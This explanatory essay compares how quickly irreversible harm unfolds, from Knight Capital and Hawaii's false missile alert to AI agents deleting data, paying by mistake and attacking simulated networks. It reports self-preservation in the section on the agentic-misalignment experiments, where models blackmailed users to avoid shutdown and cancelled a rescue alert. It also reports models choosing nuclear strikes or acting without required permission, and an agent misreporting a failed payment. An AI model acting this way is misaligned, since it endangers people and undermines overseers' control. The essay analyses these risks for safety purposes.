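Crane asked for a different protection, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. An agent can type "DELETE" into a box as easily as a person can, so Crane suggested sending the approval request to a person by text message or email. Nothing would be deleted until someone approved it, so people wouldn't have to act faster than the agent to stop it. This would slow every legitimate deletion, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

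### Is deletion irreversible if the data comes back?

PocketOS and Baude both recovered their files, so in those two cases the damage was fast but not irreversible. The September case is the best candidate for permanent loss, but it is also one of the hardest to verify. A request that looks final might count among the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic's study classed as apparently irreversible, yet its effects can still turn out to be repairable.

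But the PocketOS recovery was far from certain. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used the same type of request to delete the wrong volume, which held the company's live data. In *Postgres volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread ends with no sign of a recovery, and it doesn't mention an AI agent.

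According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers arrange their own. If it already had one for this customer, the data may still have existed when the employee gave that answer. Perhaps the backup was missing or too old, or perhaps Railway made an effort for Crane, whose post was attracting wide attention, that it hadn't made for somebody on a support forum. In any of these cases, the same request could have caused irreversible harm on 13 April but not on 24 April.

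All of these were also accidents. An agent trying to destroy data could look for files with only one copy, or start by finding the backups. It would still have failed to destroy Railway's disaster backups if, as seems likely, no customer's token can delete them. The objection therefore holds even against a hostile agent for a company with copies like that, but not for a developer whose only copy is on the computer where the agent is working.

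## Forty-five minutes of mistaken trades at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 through about four million separate trades. The damage at PocketOS also happened quickly, but it came from a single deletion request, so an overseer had only one chance to prevent it. At Knight Capital, an overseer could in principle have stopped the trading after any one of the millions of trades and prevented the rest.

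Ordinary trading software following fixed rules sent Knight's orders, with no AI agent involved. The case is useful mainly because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in unusual detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### One missed server

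Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.

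In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. On the missed server, the marker still started Power Peg.

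At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Then 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. SMARS kept sending new orders for each one, no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. Knight could reverse these positions, but only at a loss.

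Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started running on those too.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Eleven months after the accident, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges (SEC press release, 2013).

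### $115 a trade, $10 million a minute

Knight's $460 million loss averaged $115 for each of its 4 million trades, which were for about 100 shares each. A brokerage of Knight's size could take a $115 loss thousands of times a day without much trouble. Over the 45 minutes, the loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second.

The measure ρk, from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021), multiplies the largest loss one decision can cause by the number of decisions before correction. The SEC's figures give an average loss rather than a maximum, so multiplying that average by the number of decisions gives a lower limit for ρk. The figures also don't specify what counts as a decision.

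| What counts as one decision | Decisions before trading stopped | Average loss per decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade | About 4 million | $115 | $460 million |
| One customer order | 212 | $2.2 million | $460 million |
| Putting the faulty system into use | 1 | $460 million | $460 million |

The total is the same in every row, but the remedy differs. If an AI agent had chosen each trade itself, it would have taken four million actions, and a limit on its actions could have kept the loss small. If it had instead started a program that did the trading, it would have taken one action, and the same limit would not have reduced the loss. Either way, losing the money would have taken 45 minutes. A harm can therefore need millions of actions in a short time, or only one action if the program it starts is left running long enough.

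Christiano's guarantee means little until the number of decisions exceeds k², so it has no practical use at this speed. With k at 4 million, a system trading continuously at Knight's pace would need about 340 years to make that many decisions. This was far from a low-stakes setting, since a loss of ρk nearly destroyed the firm in one morning.

At the average rate of loss, stopping after five minutes would have limited the cost to about $51 million and avoided almost nine-tenths of the loss. The first five minutes probably cost less than that. The failed repair sped up the faulty trading after it had started, so the early minutes were presumably cheaper than the later ones. Knight's own orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. If the average loss per share grew in proportion to the size of the position, the total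 loss would grow with the square of the time, and five minutes would have cost only about $5.7 million.

Even a good human response would have been expensive. At its average rate, Knight would have lost about $6 million in the 35 seconds that OpenAI needs to halt a model's output in research jobs, and more than $600 million in the hour that OpenAI's full alert process can take.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. Its monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits. The mistaken positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, and at that rate a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. Even if the positions had grown a hundred times more slowly at first,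 the limit would have stopped it within a minute and a half.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a different measure for AI agents in finance, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how much it can reach. The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before review, as in the earlier estimate for irreversible tool calls. The formula suits an agent that might make one terrible payment. It is less helpful for a case like Knight's, because the probability of a harmful action reached 100% at the first faulty trade, when Knight had lost almost none of the money.

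### When a payment becomes final

Knight lost money by trading at bad prices. An agent with access to a bank account could lose money more simply, by paying the wrong person. How long the owner then has to recover the money depends on the payment method.

With many older methods, a payment can look instant to the sender but take days to reach the recipient, which leaves time to catch a mistake. Instant payments remove that delay. FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, settles each payment within seconds at any hour, and the recipient's bank must then release the money immediately, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Payments through FedNow and a similar private network are final, and a customer who enters the wrong account number may not get the money back, according to Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction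 to the incorrect account*. The recipient may refuse to return it or may already have spent it.

In November 2025 FedNow's limit for a customer payment rose from $1 million to $10 million, although banks may set lower limits, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). At the full limit, an agent given access to enough money would need 46 payments to send away as much as Knight lost.

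Card payments are easier to reverse, because the shop can issue a refund or the cardholder can dispute the charge. But disputes mostly protect people against charges they didn't authorise, and banks tend to treat an agent's purchases as authorised because the customer gave it the card. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against an agent's mistaken purchases. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user has told it only to find one. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy.

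Cryptocurrency transfers have no bank in the middle. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender can only ask for the money back.

### Two AI agents that paid by mistake

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it in February 2026 and gave it $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in its name and put 5% of the tokens in its wallet. It regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who begged for money online.

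On 22 February someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of tokens, checked its balance, and sent all of it, roughly 52 million tokens. It took two actions, a purchase and a transfer, and only the transfer did harm. Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traced the mistake to a crash earlier that day. The agent had restarted with no memory of the 5% gift, so it assumed that everything in the wallet was what it had just bought.

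Pash valued the tokens at about $450,000, some 1,500 times the intended gift. The agent's own estimate was about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). The stranger sold them within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The price was probably that low because there weren't enough buyers for so many tokens at once. The sale price is arguably the best measure of what the agent gave away. Nobody could reverse the transfer, but the publicity brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, and the owner came out ahead.

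The second case involved far less money, and a person could undo it. A reporter for The Information asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to book two nights at a hotel in California. Muse wrongly reported that the payment had failed, and it booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, saving the reporter $408 plus taxes and fees. These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written summary of the reporter's article, so they are less certain than Pash's first-hand account.

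Some financial firms have responded by refusing access. McKay (2026), in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*, reports that JPMorgan Chase keeps outside agents out of retail customers' accounts and the brokerage Charles Schwab stops Muse from moving money. Schwab's chief executive said it was blocking at most a few dozen attempts a week.

Other firms offer AI trading agents. Finder reviewed five such platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all of them leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer. Robinhood, though, keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade. The separate account is probably the better protection because it caps the total loss however fast the agent trades, provided the agent can't borrow or draw on other accounts. A notification arrives after the trade and helps only if someone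 reads it before the next one.

### $42 billion in a day

Software nearly destroyed Knight in less than an hour. Customers took about two days to bring down Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold investments and wanted to raise money. It had lost $1.8 billion on the sale, according to Good Morning America. On 9 March, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. According to *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, managers expected another $100 billion of withdrawals the next day, but California's banking regulator closed the bank first.

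Thousands of depositors made those withdrawals, each with access only to their own money. An agent with one customer's password could have emptied that customer's account, but to start a run it would have had to persuade other depositors to withdraw their money too. It could have published an alarming message in seconds, but this run was set off by the bank's own announcement, which alarmed depositors because the danger was real.

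The bank took years to become that fragile. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, it relied heavily on uninsured deposits, and it removed some of its protection against rising interest rates. It also failed its own tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals. A stronger bank might have survived the run, so the two days cover only the last stage of the collapse.

The bank's supervisors had far more time than anyone at Knight. In examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022, they identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower its rating for that risk when the bank failed.

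## Single orders that could kill, in experiments with AI models

Unlike a deletion or a payment, an order does damage only if a person or a machine acts on it. Sending the order is still a single action, and what others do afterwards doesn't count toward the agent's time. The harm one message can do therefore depends mostly on who receives it and whether they can refuse.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

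On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning to phones and televisions across the state: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The agency had been holding a drill that went wrong, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the FCC, the US communications regulator.

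The employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert did so deliberately, believing that the attack was real. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that the recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" three times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The incoming supervisor had misunderstood which shift would run the drill and wasn't in the room. Nobody else mistook the drill for an attack, but the agency let one person send a live alert. McGinnis concluded that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented the false alert.

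After that, no one else had to be persuaded, because the alert systems don't let broadcasters or wireless carriers question whether a warning is genuine. Most broadcasters and all four nationwide wireless carriers passed the message on within seconds.

The agency told the governor of its mistake at 8:09, two minutes after the alert, according to MPR News (2018). It first announced on social media at 8:20 that there was no threat. The governor repeated this at 8:24, and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The correction through the alert system came at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm.

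So noticing the error took at most two of the 38 minutes. In OpenAI's process for pausing a suspicious agent, by contrast, noticing and judging take nearly all the time. Hawaii's agency had no plan for what to do next because its checklist didn't cover correcting a false alert. With a correction ready to send, it could probably have ended the panic within a few minutes.

The agency has since begun requiring two people to approve every test and live alert, according to *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018). Fowlkes, who led the FCC's public safety bureau, also warned that a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next alert. This loss of trust is harder to reverse than the 38 minutes of fear.

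### Cancelling a call for help

In a 2025 experiment, AI models could cancel a true alert, rather than send a false one as the Hawaii employee did. The experiment was part of Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment", which placed models from several companies in invented situations where they could act against the people they worked for. In some of these situations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*).

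In the software developer Simon Willison's summary of the lethal version, an executive responsible for shutting down the model is trapped in a server room, where the heat and lack of oxygen will be fatal. An automatic alert has gone to the emergency services, and the model has a tool that can cancel it. Most of the models cancelled the alert.

The model starts with a tool that can cancel the emergency alert, and using it once is enough, so the harm needs one action and no preparation. The executive is already in danger, and the model stops the rescue. Rescuers have only as long as the executive can survive in the room, and cancelling the alert delays them past that point. A simple safeguard would prevent this, such as having the emergency services phone the building before calling off a rescue, or letting only a person on site cancel the alarm.

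Willison rightly calls the scenario "particularly contrived". It gives the model a reason to kill someone and the means to do it at the same moment, and few employers would let an office assistant cancel an emergency call. The result is evidence about what models might do with such a control, but not about how often people will give them one. Some models may also have treated the scene as fiction or a test because it was so theatrical, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

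The server-room result also comes from 2025 models. The follow-up by Lynch and colleagues describes four other failures in frontier models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling. None of these repeats the server-room scenario, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to how often models of late 2026 would cancel the alert.

### Four simulations of nuclear crises

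Four studies have tested AI models on the extreme case, an order to launch nuclear weapons. In the earliest, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), AI models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Most of the five models tested escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict.

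*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models, all now old, up to 30 rounds in which they could commit a catastrophic act such as a nuclear strike. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for one recommendation at a time, with no back-and-forth.

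| Study | Runs | Length of a run | How often models chose the worst acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Repeated simulations with each of five models | 14 turns | Nuclear use in rare cases |
| Xu and colleagues | 4,800 that tested the catastrophic act, out of 14,400 | Up to 30 rounds | Mostly 13% to 99% of runs |
| Payne | 21 games | Up to 40 turns, about 16 on average | Tactical nuclear level or higher in 95% of games, full strategic attack three times |
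| Jensen and colleagues | About 380,000 answers, including topics other than escalation | One decision | Nuclear use in at most 1.9% of any model's escalation answers |

A strike takes one action, however long the run lasts. Under Payne's rules, for example, a model could launch a full strategic attack on the first turn. The number of turns before a strike measures how long the model held back.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, 71.8% of the catastrophic decisions came within the first ten rounds. A round may represent hours or days in the scenario, but it lasts only as long as the model takes to write its answer. If that is half a minute, ten rounds take five minutes.

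### Payne's crisis games, turn by turn

Payne's games are the most detailed of the four. On each turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces an intended action and then secretly chooses an action, which may differ from the announced one. The models choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option has a hidden score, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full strategic war. Both actions take effect at the same time.

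In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached 450 or above. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the options in that range, 850 and 950, only threaten a strategic attack. Nuclear weapons may therefore have been fired in fewer than 20 games.

Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, by turn 4 of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two cases came from the game's accident rule, which gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into an attack on cities. Delegating such a decision therefore risks faulty execution as well as bad judgment.

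Payne also gives a "turns to nuclear" figure for the three games in which a model played itself: turn 1 for Gemini, turn 4 for Claude and turn 6 for GPT-5.2. The figure seems to include signals as well as nuclear strikes, because the two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. In one game with a deadline, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

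If the effect is real, it complicates using time limits as a protection. A shorter run leaves an agent less time to do harm, but an agent that knows its run is about to end may also have less reason to hold back. So far the evidence comes from a game that declared a winner at the deadline, and most office tasks don't end that way.

Payne's scenarios also pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. In the game where Gemini chose strategic war, according to the instructions, whoever struck first would probably survive, hesitation meant annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that takes those instructions at face value will attack. The rules rewarded force more generally, because the side that acted more aggressively gained territory and a large enough lead won the game. This may partly explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions.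 Payne suspects that training also contributed, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

### Rare choices, many chances

The nuclear-use rates of 1.9% and 95% differ so much partly because the first is a share of decisions and the second a share of games. Payne's 329 turns contained about 650 decisions. Payne counts 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70. So about 4% to 11% of decisions were enough to take nearly every game to that level.

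The rates in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues would also add up over many decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending nuclear use, at 1.9%. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike would be 1 − 0.981<sup>31</sup>, or about 45%. Real decisions in a crisis aren't independent, since each side reacts to the other. Still, a harm that takes one action becomes more likely as an agent gets more chances to cause it, so the length of an episode matters even for harms that take only a second.

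The benchmark results also suggest that a model's choice is hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the possible answers in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Seven of the eight models recommended this most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. The differences between countries may be sensible strategy, as the researchers note, but it is harder to justify a model giving different answers to the same question.

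### Authority in place of preparation

In all these experiments, the researchers do the preparation. A person who wanted to order a nuclear strike would first have to rise through an army, win office or seize power, which takes far more than one message. In Payne's games, a prompt makes the model a head of state. The forgotten token at PocketOS also gave a model power it hadn't had to work for, though on a smaller scale. Rivera and colleagues kept one preparatory step, requiring a nation without nuclear weapons to acquire them before it could launch any.

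Xu and colleagues also tested instructions that required the model to get permission for the catastrophic act. GPT-4o still went ahead without it in at most about 1% of runs. That is much lower than most of the rates in the main experiment, which suggests that who is entitled to decide has some effect on models' behavior. The requirement would still be a poor safeguard for a nuclear weapon, because at 1% a run, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is 63%. If the weapon system didn't accept the model's orders, the rate would be zero however the model behaved.

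The experiments are not evidence that governments are delegating this authority. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. North Korea and Israel are the only nuclear-armed states missing from that list. A government could break or drop its commitment, but real launch procedures also put people and checks between an order and a strike, and any of those people might refuse. In the simulations, the model's choice takes effect without anyone else having to carry it out.

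The more realistic danger is probably that models will advise the officials who give the orders. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may shape the assessments and options decision-makers see, even if a human makes the final choice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials will rely on such advice and approve it with little thought, so that in practice the model would make the decision. An agent in that position could cause irreversible harm by sending one persuasive message to an official who trusted it.

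The Hawaii employee sent the alert because a recording had convinced them that missiles were on their way, not because they wanted to cause a panic. Given that belief, sending it was the right thing to do. A second officer would have stopped it, because the others in the room knew it was a drill. If each of two officers mistakes a drill for an attack once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. If their mistakes instead come from the same AI-written assessment, both will be wrong once in 100 times, so requiring a second signature gives no extra protection.

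## The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had prepared for at least six months, and they switched off the substations within about an hour. They had to steal passwords and learn how the three companies ran their networks, whereas the AI models in the crisis games were given their authority in a prompt.

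The 2015 attack was the first cyberattack publicly acknowledged to have caused power cuts, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies, and SANS trains security specialists. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government agency CISA, attributes the attack to hackers working for the Russian state. The alert is based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, because the American team that travelled there couldn't review the technical evidence independently.

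### Months of preparation, an hour of execution

The timeline below combines those two accounts with a later reconstruction, Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first way in |
| March 2015 | More emails reached a power company in western Ukraine |
| The following months | The attackers stole passwords, studied the control systems and probably tested their tools |
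| 23 December 2015, about 3:30 p.m. | They began switching off substations at two companies |
| About 4 p.m. | They began at the third company |
| About six hours after the attack began | Engineers had restored the supply by hand |
| Late February 2016 | The companies were still operating substations by hand |

The sources disagree about when preparation began. Idaho National Laboratory counts from May 2014, 575 days before the power cut, though it calls this only the likely first entry. E-ISAC and SANS put the first access more than six months before the attack and start their timeline in March 2015. The May 2014 email was part of a campaign against Ukraine's railway administration, so the attackers may not have been planning a blackout yet. March 2015 is probably the better starting point for estimating how long this attack took to prepare.

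Even six months is about 4,400 times as long as the hour of execution, and 575 days is 13,800 times as long, so timing only the switching would leave out nearly all of the attack's duration.

These are calendar times, not hours of work. The attackers may have left the networks alone for weeks, waited for a suitable date or spent much of the time on other targets. CISA reports that intruders also entered three other organisations without disrupting their operations. A team working on nothing else could presumably have finished sooner, but nobody outside the attackers' team knows by how much.

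The three companies used different control software, so the attackers had to learn each system. E-ISAC and SANS were more impressed by this patient study of the networks, and the coordination it allowed, than by any of the attackers' tools. They also had high confidence that the attackers had tested their tools in advance, probably on their own equipment.

Carrying out the attack took at least dozens of actions, because the attackers had to switch off many substations. Idaho National Laboratory puts the number of substations above 50. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 and think the real total was higher. Their figure of 30 for one company alone also implies a higher total. CISA says several people worked at once. A single agent that already had access could switch off 50 substations in 50 minutes if it switched off one a minute.

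Operators at one company noticed the attack immediately because they saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves. Despite the attack's slow pace, they couldn't interrupt it, because the attackers took over their workstations and locked them out, according to E-ISAC and SANS.

The defenders had a much better chance of catching the attackers during the six months of preparation than during the hour of the attack, because they had more opportunities to notice them. Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 signs that the attackers' earlier activity could have produced, and judges that staff would have been fairly likely to notice 34 of them. The laboratory made this judgment years later, when it knew what to look for.

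### The power came back, but some equipment didn't

Engineers ended the blackout by going to the substations and operating them by hand. One company reported a three-hour outage, while Idaho National Laboratory gives six hours for the whole attack. The attackers had tried to slow the response by disrupting telephones and backup power, but they hadn't damaged the grid badly enough to prevent a manual restart.

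The attackers permanently disabled some of the devices that let control rooms operate substations remotely, and they wiped computers. Customers lost power for an evening, but more than two months later the power companies still couldn't operate the substations remotely.

The company could replace a broken device of this kind, so the damage is irreversible only in the narrow sense that nobody could repair it. Whether the wider harm is irreversible depends on what happens before the replacement arrives. Ukraine's engineers could keep the grid running by hand, but a more automated grid, with fewer staff who knew how to do that, might have left customers without power for much longer. Damage to larger equipment would also take longer to fix, since manufacturers usually build big transformers to order and a replacement can take a year or more.

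E-ISAC and SANS rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low, because it affected a small share of customers for a few hours. That rating seems fair for the blackout as it happened. But an outage of a few hours can also do irreversible harm, because it can kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into networks and studying them is mostly work at a computer, so AI might do it much faster than people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks on its own.

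One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Progress after that was quick. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with the initial access that the Ukraine attackers had to gain by email.

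On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which it says has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

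| Range | Model | Runs that finished the attack | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
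| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost $168. The fastest attack took less than the eight hours that an agent might need for a week of human work, on the scale given earlier. The median attack took more than eight hours but well under a day.

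In a long attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard, that they succeed or fail independently and that one failure ends the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability q, the chance of finishing is q<sup>32</sup>. Raising q from about 96.3% to about 98.4% then doubles the share of attempts that finish, from 30% to 60%.

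This is only a rough picture, because real steps aren't equally hard and a model can often recover from a mistake. The samples are also small. The difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten could be partly luck, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time. But the general pattern is clear enough. The need for many steps used to protect networks from AI agents, because an agent was likely to fail at one of them, and that protection can disappear within a few months.

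The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to finishing The Last Ones. The same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which suggests that better security makes a difference. That security didn't keep out GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may have slowed them down.

### What the simulations leave out

AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. On a real network, an attacker that sets off an alarm may lose access it spent days gaining, so it might have to work slowly or pause after each step. The times measured on these ranges leave out the time an attacker would spend staying hidden.

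Zero Energy is closer to a real company's network, but it had no security team watching either. A setup error also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The results are more relevant to cases where someone steals a model or gets round its safeguards, or where a model pursues a harmful aim of its own.

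A fifteen-hour attack would give a real security team far more time to respond than the nine seconds at PocketOS did. Even an hour's response time, as in OpenAI's process for pausing a suspicious agent, would be short enough if an alarm came in the first half of the run. A range without defenders can't measure whether one would.

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but other tests suggest that the best models are still unreliable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in 59% of Irregular's end-to-end attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

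The 900-fold difference between the 575 days in Ukraine and Astra's 15.4 hours doesn't show how much faster AI is, because the two attacks were too different. Zero Energy is a single simulated company with no people in it. The Ukraine attackers broke into three real companies, had to wait for employees to open emails, and went unnoticed, or at least weren't stopped, for months. AISI hasn't published how long Zero Energy takes a human, which would allow a fairer comparison. The simulations do support the narrower conclusion that the computer work in such an attack no longer has to take months.

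### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

There is less evidence from real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign that the company had found and stopped. The hackers used Claude Code, and Anthropic had high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that AI automated 80–90% of the intrusion work against about 30 organisations. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reported that the hackers breached only a few of these organisations.

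This campaign was spying, so it is only indirect evidence about blackouts. But spies and saboteurs need much the same preparation, because both have to get in, find their way around and reach the systems they are targeting. The campaign also faced real defenders, which the simulations lack, and it mostly failed.

Automating 90% of the work doesn't make an attack 90% shorter. Suppose that F is the time taken by the parts AI can't speed up, W is the time that everything else used to take, and AI does that work s times as fast. The total time is then

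T = F + W/s

T can't fall below F, however large s becomes. If people still did 10–20% of the work at their old pace, the whole attack could be at most five to ten times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, six months of preparation would still take 18 to 37 days.

That assumes each share of the work took the same share of the time, which may be wrong. F could be an hour if the human part consisted of a few quick approvals, or most of the six months if it consisted of waiting for someone at the target to make a mistake. In Zero Energy, F was close to zero because the simulation needed no human work and had no employees to wait for.

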